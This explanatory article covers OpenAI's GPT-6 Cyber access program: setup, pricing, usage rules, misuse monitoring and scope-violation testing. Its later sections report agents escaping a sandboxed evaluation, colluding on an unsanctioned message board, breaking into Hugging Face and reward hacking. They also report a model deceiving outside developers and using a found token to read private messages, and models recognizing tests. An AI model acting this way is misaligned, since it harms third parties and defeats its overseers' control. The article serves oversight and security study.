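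Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that the company had since made clear to customers they could still opt out of model training. Matin said OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse, because Daybreak often involves higher-risk activity. If OpenAI keeps to this, it addresses the fear of competition, but researchers who opt out of training still cannot stop OpenAI from using their sessions for safety purposes.

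## From approval to the first request in the API and Codex

Suppose the online shop is a large retailer that OpenAI has approved for both Daybreak Red and GPT-6 Cyber. Its testers still can't use the model, because OpenAI leaves every Daybreak control off after approval. The shop's administrators have to turn on access for particular people and programs, and OpenAI emails an administrator when the account is ready for this.

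The shop has two accounts to set up: an API organization for software that calls OpenAI's models, and a ChatGPT workspace for staff who sign in by name. Turning on Red in one has no effect on the other.

### A separate project for security work

An API organization contains projects, each with its own settings and API keys. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with every request so that OpenAI can identify the project. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak in an organization's default project, so the shop creates a new one for its security team. An organization owner opens the new project's settings, turns on Daybreak Red and saves the change, which may not take effect for about 15 minutes.

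The separate project keeps GPT-6 Cyber away from the shop's other software. For example, the shop may already use OpenAI's API for a customer service chatbot. If Red applied to the whole organization, a mistake in the chatbot's code could let customers send hacking requests to a model meant for the testers. OpenAI forbids such use by outsiders. Some customers had to open a second API organization to separate the two kinds of traffic. OpenAI now accepts a separate project instead where its project controls are available.

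This protection fails if a developer copies the security project's key into the chatbot, because the key is valid and the project setting does not distinguish a tester's request from a customer's.

Only an organization owner, not the person who runs the project, can turn on Red, which stops a team from giving itself access without the company's knowledge. An attacker who took over an owner's account could still turn it on. According to TrustList, OpenAI requires Red customers to enforce multi-factor authentication as well as single sign-on, so a stolen password alone should not be enough to log in.

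The team then creates a key in the new project, because keys from the shop's other projects do not work for this. Any tool the team moves to the new project also needs the new key. People often leak keys by accident, such as by publishing code that contains them. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced an alternative called workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through another service and receives a token that soon expires, which limits how long a thief could use it. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-6 Cyber cover only project keys, so the shop would have to ask whether it can use tokens instead.

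### What the IP allowlist stops

By default, OpenAI also requires an IP allowlist for API access to GPT-6 Cyber. An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection, and the allowlist contains the addresses from which the shop may send requests. According to OpenAI's developer guide *IP allowlist*, the company rejects requests from all other addresses, even those with a valid key.

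The shop has to list the public address that OpenAI sees, which may differ from the address of the tester's own computer. Computers in an office usually share one public address. A tester who works from home has a different one and will be locked out unless the request goes through the company's network. The list can have up to 50 entries, but each entry can be a range of addresses, so an overly broad range could admit thousands of machines unrelated to the team.

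The allowlist is most useful when a key is stolen. If a tester accidentally publishes the project's key, OpenAI will reject requests from a criminal elsewhere who copies it. Without the allowlist, the criminal could use GPT-6 Cyber in the shop's name and at its expense until someone noticed and canceled the key.

It does not stop a malicious employee who has the key and works from the office, or an intruder who controls a computer on an approved network and sends requests through it. The flaw in the photo upload page could let an intruder do this if the web server and the testers share a public address. The shop can reduce this risk by giving the testers an address that its other machines cannot use.

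Under OpenAI's rules, a project with its own allowlist doesn't use the organization's list. If a company discovers an intruder in one of its offices and removes that office from the organization's list, but its security project has its own list that includes the office, the project will keep accepting requests from there until someone changes that list too.

The allowlist covers only API requests. It does not restrict who can sign in to OpenAI's developer website, where an organization owner can edit the list. An attacker with an owner's account could therefore add a new address from anywhere.

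A spending cap limits some of the damage that the allowlist cannot prevent. Since July, customers have been able to set a monthly limit for a project, and OpenAI rejects further requests once the project reaches it. Since August, customers have also been able to see usage and costs for each key, which makes an unexpected burst of activity easier to spot. But OpenAI's Linux search cost roughly $1,280 per exploited vulnerability, and at that average, an insider could still produce three exploits under a $5,000 cap.

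The words "by default" suggest that OpenAI makes exceptions to the allowlist rule, but it has not described any. Private Link, which carries requests from a private network on Microsoft's Azure cloud, does not work with the allowlist, so a company that connects through it would need either an exception or a different connection.

### The first request

With the project, key and network ready, the testers can send a request to the Responses API. The key travels separately, in the request's header, and the body can be as short as this:

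```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6-cyber",
  "access_programs": { "cyber": "daybreak_red" },
  "input": "Find out whether the upload page in our local test copy accepts files that are not images. Write a repeatable test."
}
```

The first line selects the model, and the second selects the access tier, which determines how strict the safeguards are. These settings are separate, so if the testers set the tier to `daybreak_red` but leave the model as `gpt-5.6-cyber`, the request goes to that older model rather than to GPT-6 Cyber.

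The tier setting does not grant approval either. Anyone can type `daybreak_red` into a request, so OpenAI has to check the setting against its records of what the organization and project may use. An organization that has Red but isn't approved for GPT-6 Cyber can send the request above and still not get the model.

The setting lets a team use different safeguards for different jobs. For example, the shop can put `standard` in requests from a routine code review tool, so that a mistake in the tool is less likely to produce a working attack. OpenAI tells customers to use `daybreak_blue` for GPT-6 Sol, even if they have Red.

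Leaving the setting out is risky because the default depends on the model. As of October, models that need Red selected it automatically if the customer had permission, according to OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response*. But GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer general-purpose model, uses standard safeguards unless the request specifies otherwise. TrustList reports that requests to GPT-6 Cyber must include `daybreak_red`.

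The shop should also use the model's exact name. OpenAI's alias for its latest Red model, `gpt-daybreak-red-latest`, still pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber in late September, and OpenAI said it would update the alias as new models came out. A customer using the alias could get the older model without noticing, or switch to a more expensive one when OpenAI updates it.

The data OpenAI returns with each answer includes the access tier it used, so the testers can confirm that Red was on. The API's list of available models is not a reliable check because it may omit a Daybreak model that the customer can access.

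Several different mistakes can make the first request fail, and the response often shows which one to look for.

| What comes back | Likely cause | What the shop should check |
|---|---|---|
| Error 401, `ip_not_authorized` | The request came from an address outside the allowlist | The public address, and which list applies to the project |
| Error 403 | The request needs Daybreak access that the project does not have | Approval, the project's Red setting and the key |
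| Error 429 | Spending has reached the monthly cap, if the shop set one | The project's and organization's limits |
| `cyber_policy` error | A system-level safeguard blocked the request | The model and tier, and whether the task looks clearly authorized |
| A written refusal | The model declined the task | The same, although a refusal can occur with correct settings |

A change to the allowlist or the project can take 15 minutes to take effect, so an error just after setup may go away on its own. If the project uses Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep prompts and responses, the customer generally also has to set up Private Safety Processing, an automated misuse check. If a request still fails, OpenAI asks for the exact error, the request ID and the time the request was sent. It warns customers not to include private keys or details of exploit targets unless it specifically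 asks for them.

### Two ways to sign in to Codex

The testers will probably do most of their daily work in Codex. They can sign in with the shop's ChatGPT workspace or with the API key they already have, and the shop's controls depend on which they use.

For ChatGPT sign-in, a workspace owner decides who gets access. OpenAI recommends first turning off both Daybreak tiers in the workspace's default settings, which keeps new employees from getting Red automatically. The owner then turns on Blue and Red for a role that only the testers have, and the change takes about 10 minutes.

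Roles can still be too broad. An employee may have one role directly and others through groups, and may keep them after moving to another job. The owner therefore has to check both direct and group assignments.

Each tester also has a Daybreak toggle in the Codex app, which is off by default. It keeps people with Red access from accidentally using reduced refusals for ordinary programming. It doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, because the person who writes the request also controls the toggle. Forgetting to turn it on is a more common problem, and a general-purpose model then gives its standard refusals. GPT-6 Cyber has no standard version, so Codex presumably cannot use it with the toggle off.

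If a tester signs in with an API key, access depends on the project rather than the tester's role in the workspace. OpenAI's setup guide says there is no separate Daybreak control for API-key sign-in, but its more recently updated overview describes a toggle in version 26.1013.0 of the Codex app and later. The toggle for ChatGPT sign-in arrived earlier, in version 26.908.40834. The shop can avoid most of this confusion by installing the latest version and looking for the toggle.

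In the Codex command-line tool, version 0.163.0 or later, a tester types `/daybreak` to turn on Daybreak. An automated job can turn it on in the command that starts Codex. Based on OpenAI's example for GPT-6 Sol, the command for GPT-6 Cyber would be `codex -m gpt-6-cyber -c daybreak=true`. Naming the model in the command also helps when it is missing from the menu.

| | ChatGPT sign-in | API-key sign-in |
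|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | Workspace owner, through roles | Organization owner, through the project |
| What the tester needs | A company login | The project's key |
| Network restriction | Separate allowlist, normally optional | API allowlist, required by default |
| Likely weak point | A role that includes too many people | A key that someone copies or shares |

The most important difference is that the API's network allowlist does not cover people who sign in with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes a separate, optional feature for Enterprise and Edu workspaces. OpenAI checks a customer's security setup before it allows GPT-6 Cyber in Codex, but it has not said whether that check includes the workspace allowlist. A company could therefore restrict its API traffic to one office while its testers could still reach the same model through Codex from any network.

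ChatGPT sign-in is probably still the better choice for the shop's human testers, because each has a separate login. If five testers share an API key, the usage record for that key won't show which of them sent a request, and the shop has to replace the key whenever one of them leaves. Automated jobs have no person to log in, so a project key suits them better.

OpenAI advises customers to start with a small task on one repository or branch, and to name who will run it and who will review the result. The shop might begin with only the upload page, on a test copy of the server.

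### Limits and prices

GPT-6 Cyber accepts up to 922,000 tokens per request and can write up to 128,000, according to TrustList, which took its figures from OpenAI's model page. *Daybreak Red*, an OpenAI model page from September, gives an input limit of 272,000 tokens for GPT-5.6-Cyber, less than a third as many. The larger limit lets the testers include more of the web server's code in one request, which helps when a flaw depends on how distant parts of a program interact.

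The model does not support Batch, OpenAI's service for processing a large queue of requests later at a discount. The shop can still test suspected flaws overnight, but its software has to send each request through the normal API at full price.

TrustList lists Chat Completions as supported, but OpenAI doesn't explain how to select Red there, so the shop should use the Responses API. GPT-5.6-Cyber did not work with Chat Completions, and GPT-6.1 Terra works there only with standard safeguards.

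TrustList does not give a requests-per-minute limit for GPT-6 Cyber. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, the limit in September ranged from 500 to 15,000 depending on the customer's usage tier, which rises with spending. OpenAI may have set different limits for a model that costs more and has far fewer users, so the shop should check its own account before planning a large search.

TrustList also does not say whether customers can fine-tune GPT-6 Cyber (train it further on their own examples). They could not fine-tune GPT-5.6-Cyber, and OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users.

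The table compares prices per million tokens. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6-Cyber are from late September. Cached input is text that OpenAI has stored from an earlier request, so the model does not have to reprocess it in full.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | $12.50 | $1.25 | $75 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $20 | $2 | $100 |

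GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much as Astra, although it scored only 14% higher on ExploitGym. Its input costs 60% more than GPT-5.6-Cyber's, and its output costs a third more.

Suppose the testers send 200,000 tokens of code and get back 20,000 tokens of analysis and tests. The input costs $4 and the output $2. An agent such as Codex may need dozens of requests for one task, many of them containing the same code. Storing that code costs $5 for 30 minutes (at $25 per million tokens) or $10 for 12 hours, and each later request can then reuse it for 40 cents instead of $4.

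The prices in the table are for shorter requests. For Astra, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half when a request is long. TrustList does not give long-request prices for GPT-6 Cyber, so a request that fills its large input limit may cost more than the table shows.

### Availability on Amazon Bedrock

As of November 30, OpenAI still listed only GPT-5.6-Cyber for Daybreak Red customers on Amazon Bedrock. Companies that buy all their AI models through Bedrock therefore have to use OpenAI's own API or Codex to get GPT-6 Cyber.

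Even the older model is restricted on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Daybreak Red*, Amazon launched it there on August 12 in one region, Ohio, and supports only the Responses API. Amazon charges $13.75 per million input tokens and $82.50 per million output tokens, 10% more than OpenAI's September prices. Customers also need OpenAI's approval before they can request access from Amazon.

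## Rules of use and how OpenAI detects misuse

Once the shop has finished its setup, its testers could ask the model for an attack on anyone's server, but OpenAI allows Daybreak customers to do only lawful security work on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. It holds customers responsible for staying within those limits.

### Permitted and forbidden uses

Customers may review code, analyze malware, hunt for intruders in their network, and write rules that detect an attack. Red customers may also do penetration testing, develop exploits, and check whether an attacker could chain several flaws together, such as the one in the upload page and a kernel flaw.

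Other rules limit who may use the model. A customer may not resell its access, pass outsiders' requests on to the model (proxying), or embed the model in a product that outsiders use. Suppose the shop also hosts stores for small merchants. It could not give them a button that uses GPT-6 Cyber to check their stores for flaws, even if each merchant checked only its own store, because OpenAI has not vetted the merchants.

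OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy prohibits customers from using OpenAI's services to facilitate cyber abuse, defined as "the compromise of the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system". An attacker compromises integrity by changing data or software, confidentiality by reading secrets, and availability by taking a system offline. The definition also covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or "in excess of granted authorization".

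The first part, read literally, covers every successful penetration test, since a tester who gets a program running on the shop's server has compromised its integrity. OpenAI can't mean that, because it offers Red for this work. Whether a test counts as abuse must depend on permission and intent. A tester who has permission but copies customer records to sell them commits abuse, and so does a well-meaning tester who attacks a stranger's server without asking.

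OpenAI allows the in-house test, which is the easy case. The shop's employees attack the upload page on a test copy of the server that the shop owns, and the shop has told them to do it.

Suppose the shop instead hires a consultancy with its own access to GPT-6 Cyber, and gives it written permission to attack the web server. The attack is not abuse, because the owner has agreed to it. But the consultancy must also belong to the partner program, or it will break OpenAI's access rules.

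During the job, the consultancy's tester finds a password that also opens the payment processor's system, and logs in to see how much damage a thief could do. This is abuse even though the tester means no harm and plans to warn everyone, because the shop never gave permission to enter that system and had no right to give it. The tester should have reported the reused password and stopped there. Taking the shop's own website offline in breach of the contract would also be abuse.

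### Rules for partners

Members of the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program can use the models for client tests. They can also use them in security products and in managed services, where a firm runs another company's security, according to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*.

Partners' products that call a cyber model come close to the embedding that OpenAI forbids elsewhere. If a partner sells a scanner that calls the model whenever a client clicks a button, the client is in some sense using the model. However, the partner can design the product so that clients cannot write their own prompts.

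UC Today lists identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations, defined testing boundaries and human oversight among the program's controls. The testing boundaries could be especially useful if partners have to send them to OpenAI before a test, because OpenAI could then compare the model's activity with the agreed targets.

### Blocked, slowed and rerouted requests

OpenAI says some safeguards remain after approval and can interrupt requests that appear high-risk, fall outside ordinary defensive work, look offensive or abusive, or are too ambiguous to complete safely.

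These criteria are awkward for penetration testers, whose work is offensive by definition. Testers can reduce the ambiguity by naming the test copy, the goal and the limits of the test in their request. This gives a filter more information than "write an exploit for this page", though a criminal can add the same details.

When OpenAI reroutes a request, a fallback model answers it and the user may see a message about the switch. If the fallback model finds no way to exploit an upload page, a tester who overlooks the message could conclude that the page is safer than it is.

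NeuralTrust, a company that sells security products for AI systems, has described how OpenAI's filters work on the GPT-5.6 models. A fast classifier picks out text about cyber or biological topics, and a second model decides whether the response breaks OpenAI's policy. On two of the models, a further check monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer. If OpenAI uses the same design for GPT-6 Cyber, the first classifier will flag nearly everything, because nearly every request is about cybersecurity. OpenAI would then rely almost entirely on the second model to tell good requests from bad ones.

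For organizations without Zero Data Retention (ZDR), OpenAI sets thresholds for suspicious cyber activity. If a customer's traffic exceeds them, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw the customer's access to a model, and further requests then return the `cyber_policy` error. The same error can appear when OpenAI blocks a single request, so the customer may need to contact support to find out which has happened.

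Customers can attach a safety identifier to their requests to distinguish one user from another. OpenAI could presumably use these identifiers to suspend one tester and let the others keep working.

### What OpenAI keeps by default

Without zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can include a customer's prompts and responses, along with the results of automated checks. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. The Responses API also stores responses for 30 days by default so that customers can retrieve them. OpenAI does not train its models on API data unless the customer opts in.

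A security team's logs would be valuable to a thief because they might contain a working exploit for a flaw the company has not yet fixed, along with the name of the vulnerable server. Under the default settings, OpenAI can keep these logs for a month, which is a good reason for a security team to want zero data retention (ZDR).

Daybreak approval does not include ZDR, so the shop would have to request it separately. It could then turn on ZDR for only its security project. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

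### How Private Safety Processing works

ZDR makes misuse harder to detect because OpenAI does not keep earlier requests to compare with new ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. For example, someone might ask on Monday how to tell which software a web server runs, on Tuesday for a file that gets past an upload check, and on Wednesday how to copy a large database without slowing the server down. A security team could have good reasons for each question, but someone who asks all three about a competitor's server is probably planning to steal its data.

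Private Safety Processing (PSP) is OpenAI's attempt to find such patterns without reading customers' data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the August announcement of the system, also mentions people who repeatedly probe the safeguards or coordinate across several accounts. For a customer with ZDR, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The customer sets up storage that it controls, which holds its prompts and the model's responses.
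2. OpenAI's existing automated checks examine each exchange separately, as they did before.
3. PSP examines related exchanges together and looks for signs of misuse.
4. If it finds any, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, without the text that caused it. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the customer, which can investigate using its own records. If it wants to appeal or explain its work, it can choose to send some of them to OpenAI.

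OpenAI requires PSP for any GPT-6 Cyber project that uses ZDR, but a customer that accepts the default logs does not need it. By contrast, Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR after notifying the customer in writing, and use either Private Retention or Safety Retention instead. It reserves Safety Retention for cases where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

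| Arrangement | Where prompts and responses stay | Can OpenAI staff read them? |
|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI's logs, normally for up to 30 days | Possibly |
| ZDR alone | OpenAI does not keep them | No |
| ZDR with PSP | Storage that the customer controls | Only what the customer shares |
| Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's systems | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag | Yes, the flagged content |

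Under all of these arrangements, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for staff to review, because US law requires it to report such material.

The August announcement also describes a version in which OpenAI stores the data but only the customer has the encryption keys. Automated systems can still analyze the content.

### Why permission is hard to check

OpenAI monitors customers' prompts and the model's outputs, which normally do not include the contract or employer's instructions authorizing a test. Even if a tester pastes a contract into a prompt, it may be forged.

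Checking whether the customer owns the target would not solve this, because a consultancy's targets always belong to someone else and many companies run their websites on rented cloud servers. OpenAI could ask customers to prove they control a website by placing a particular file on it, as some other online services do. That might work for the shop's live server but would be pointless for a test copy on a tester's laptop.

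Looking at several exchanges together may also be less useful for detecting misuse of GPT-6 Cyber than of other models. A red team imitates a real attacker, so a series of requests that resembles an attack may just be the team doing its job. The same series would be much more suspicious from an ordinary business that uses a general-purpose model to write product descriptions. PSP could still pick up other warning signs, such as repeated attempts to get around a refusal.

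Some misuse would not appear in the monitored data. A Red customer can use GPT-6 Cyber to develop a Linux kernel exploit on its own computer without breaking any rule about targets, since anyone can install Linux and test it. The exploit may also work on millions of other people's machines. If an employee later uses it to attack them without the model's help, OpenAI has no further request to examine. This seems to me the most serious gap in the monitoring, and the main protections against it are careful vetting and quick patching.

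PSP involves a trade-off between privacy and enforcement. OpenAI's staff cannot read the flagged content, so they cannot tell a red team from a real attacker on their own. An honest customer can settle the matter by sharing its contract and records. If a dishonest customer refuses, OpenAI must either act on little more than a category and a severity level or drop the matter.

Sending the full alert to the customer makes sense if a single employee is misusing the model, because the employer knows which systems that employee had permission to test. But if the whole company is dishonest, it learns from the alert that OpenAI has noticed something. OpenAI did not explain in August what would happen if a customer deleted or altered the stored exchanges.

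Customers can enforce the limits of a test more directly than OpenAI can. OpenAI advises developers to deny unauthorized actions, pause ambiguous or high-risk ones until a person approves them, keep audit logs, and set up independent network restrictions. If the shop's network blocks connections from the testers' machines to the payment processor, a tester cannot use the stolen password from those machines, whatever GPT-6 Cyber outputs.

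### Error rates, audits and known misuse

OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.6 system card that its safeguards were meant to make malicious use at scale harder while still allowing everyday security work. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. That search is less relevant to GPT-6 Cyber because approved customers can get help with exploits without a jailbreak.

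According to NeuralTrust, OpenAI has also reported the recall of its GPT-5.6 monitoring, which is the share of policy-breaking responses the monitoring catches. The figure applies to a different generation of models and does not measure how well OpenAI can identify a criminal among approved penetration testers.

The rate of false alarms matters just as much. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 series of requests are abusive, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be genuine. OpenAI would then have to investigate many innocent customers or ignore most alerts. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever misuse is rare.

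The August announcement of PSP gave no error rates and named no outside auditor. Irregular and AISI have tested what Astra can do, but those tests do not measure how well OpenAI detects misuse by approved customers. As of early December 2026, no outside audit of the monitoring of GPT-6 Cyber customers was publicly known.

No public report had appeared of a customer misusing GPT-6 Cyber, or of OpenAI suspending one for doing so. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards work. The model had been out for a month, few organizations had access to it, and neither OpenAI nor a suspended customer would have much reason to publicize a suspension. The Blue accounts mentioned earlier lost access because of a verification error by OpenAI.

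OpenAI could publish the number of alerts, suspensions and successful appeals without revealing anyone's prompts. GPT-6 Cyber has so few customers that figures for that model alone might identify one of them, but totals for all of Daybreak Red would be much less likely to do so.

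## Training and testing the model to stay on authorized targets

OpenAI uses vetting and monitoring to stop dishonest customers, but an honest customer can also cause a break-in unintentionally. Suppose the shop's testers tell GPT-6 Cyber to attack the upload page and leave the model running overnight. The attack on the page fails, but the model finds the password that also opens the payment processor's system and uses it to break in, which nobody at the shop asked it to do.

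OpenAI's own agents did something similar in July 2026, on a much larger scale.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026), the company was running a large group of agents on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test, in an environment with no direct internet access. The agents escaped through an unknown flaw in an internal software repository and broke into Hugging Face while pursuing their assigned task. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since deactivated.

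OpenAI's technical report says agents had earlier used the same repository to pass messages to one another in May, and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

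OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than stealing the answers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the groups to examine only July 7 to 13, which excluded the warnings of May and June.

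A critique on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly mundane and, unlike METR, quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. That reasoning would help outsiders judge whether better-sealed test environments are enough or the models need different training.

On November 16, eleven days after the release of GPT-6 Cyber, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The missed warnings seem likely to help the state argue that the attack was foreseeable.

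In another case that summer, separate from the Hugging Face one, AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had exceeded the scope of a routine test that began on July 25, this time inside simulated networks. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 events AISI identified.

### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Suppose a model has to break into a practice server and instead breaks into the system that keeps the score. If the scoring software counts this as a success, training makes the model more likely to do it again, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

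Johnson reported that OpenAI has worked harder since the summer to reduce reward hacking. Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher who works on training and sandboxing, told journalists that people worried about causing an incident like the one at Hugging Face while testing their own company. He said OpenAI had therefore tried to make GPT-6 Cyber good at following instructions about what it should and should not touch.

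OpenAI has not explained this training in much detail. It wrote that training for Astra, which GPT-6 Cyber is based on, penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions when they come up in other tasks. OpenAI did not build training exercises around planted targets or try to reproduce the Hugging Face incident.

GPT-6 Cyber may have had more direct practice. Johnson reports that its training included a simulated evaluation meant to mimic the incident. This does not contradict OpenAI's statement about Astra, because GPT-6 Cyber received further training, but it affects how much we can conclude from its test results. A model that has practiced on a close copy of the test may do well without being more careful elsewhere. OpenAI may have used the simulation only to check the model's progress, which would make this less of a problem.

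### The honeypot test

OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot after the incident. In computer security, a honeypot is a system that someone deliberately leaves open to attack to see who attacks it.

The model gets one of the hardest ExploitGym problems, where it has to retrieve hidden text by exploiting a specified target. OpenAI puts a second copy of the text in a nearby service outside the assignment. In one version, this service imitates an internal software repository and has a flaw that lets an ordinary user become an administrator. Attacking it takes about as much work as one of the easier ExploitGym problems, far less than the assigned task. Any attack on the surrounding services counts as a violation.

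OpenAI chose extremely difficult or impossible problems for the test because a model that can solve its assignment doesn't need to cheat.

Riley reported the results for the two cyber models. "Deployment safety instructions" are presumably written rules that the model receives along with its task.

| Model | Safety instructions | Graded runs with a violation | Expected in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
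| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No | 5.51% | 551 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | 0.07% | 7 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Yes | None observed | Unknown, possibly above zero |

Without the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds about 79 times less often than its predecessor. But seven violations in 10,000 runs (0.07%) could still matter to a customer that uses many agents at once. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 equally difficult runs has about an even chance of producing at least one violation. Most security work is easier than these problems and less likely to prompt the model to look for a shortcut, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower.

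Riley does not say whether OpenAI adds the safety instructions to every customer's requests. If customers have to write their own, a short API request that only describes the task is closer to the test that left them out.

In results that OpenAI published in September, Astra never attacked the honeypots, which were easier targets than the assigned problem, even though it solved that problem in only 1.3% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypots in 55.4% of runs at its maximum reasoning setting. OpenAI ran both models without its cyber safeguards.

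The September and November results probably come from different versions of the test, so Astra's zero and GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07% don't show that cyber training made the model slightly more likely to violate scope. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from Sol and trained it to refuse less, yet its violation rate in November was a tenth of Sol's in September. OpenAI may have used different problems, reasoning settings or rules for counting an attack. Astra's result still suggests that much of the improvement came with the general-purpose model, before OpenAI trained the cyber version.

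### How low the true rate could be

A model that rarely breaks a rule may still show no violations in testing. If the true violation rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the usual 95% upper bound on the true rate, known as the rule of three.

| Runs without a violation | Upper bound on the true rate | Violations per 10,000 runs at that rate |
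|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |

Riley does not report the number of runs for GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI does not report it in its account of the Astra test, so the bound for either zero cannot be calculated from these figures.

If the 0.07% figure is the share of runs with a violation, rounded to two decimal places, it must come from at least 1,334 runs, because one violation in fewer runs would round to 0.08% or more. It could mean one violation in about 1,400 runs or seven in 10,000.

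The number of runs matters a great deal for judging the safety instructions. If the instructions had no effect and the model violated scope in 0.07% of runs with or without them, OpenAI would still have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing zero violations in 1,400 runs. In 10,000 runs, that chance would be less than 1 in 1,000. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many runs included the instructions and how many did not.

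GPT-6 Cyber's improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber is too large to be luck. Even with 1,400 runs for each model, GPT-5.6-Cyber would have had about 77 violations, compared with one for GPT-6 Cyber.

The bounds also assume that each run provides new information. If OpenAI repeated the same few dozen problems many times, the repeat runs would add less information, and the true rate could be higher than the rule-of-three bound.

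### Results in other settings

Repeating a honeypot test, however many times, doesn't show how the model behaves in a different kind of situation. The Astra test had two planted services, and OpenAI cautioned that the test provides limited evidence about other tasks. AISI tested a different situation and got a much worse result.

AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for outside open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra went out of scope in two of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

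Astra had no violations in one test and a 12% violation rate in the other, though both used hard security problems with a tempting way around them. Perhaps OpenAI's training taught Astra to leave nearby test equipment alone, but not other systems on the internet. GPT-6 Cyber's extra scope training may have improved on AISI's results for Astra, but the honeypot score alone cannot establish that.

An explicit limit reduced Astra's violations about thirtyfold in the AISI test. The shop's testers should therefore write down which systems are off limits, including the payment processor's, even if the limits seem obvious.

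In one OpenAI test, models doing ordinary, mostly low-stakes office tasks were supposed to respect barriers such as an "access denied" message. Astra still looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Its monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehavior 34 times and Sol 73 times, but Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages without explicit permission, which closely resembles the shop's problem with the reused password.

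The Hugging Face agents had also worked together, and Astra did better on a test of this behavior. OpenAI gave the models access to a simulated message board filled with improper instructions. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of samples at the maximum reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that it could infer little about the model's alignment from low rates of misbehavior, given this awareness and the short testing period.

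OpenAI looked for the same problem in the honeypot test by having another model read Astra's reasoning. That reasoning often addressed how the test worked, but mostly whether the assigned problem was intentionally impossible. Sol's reasoning also addressed the planted targets. Astra's result is somewhat reassuring, because a model that avoids a honeypot only after recognizing the trap has not shown that it respects limits. However, the method detects only reasoning that the model writes down, and Astra can control that text better than earlier models could.

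In the staff coding tasks, Astra showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of cases. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so test recognition probably doesn't fully explain Astra's better behavior on these tasks.

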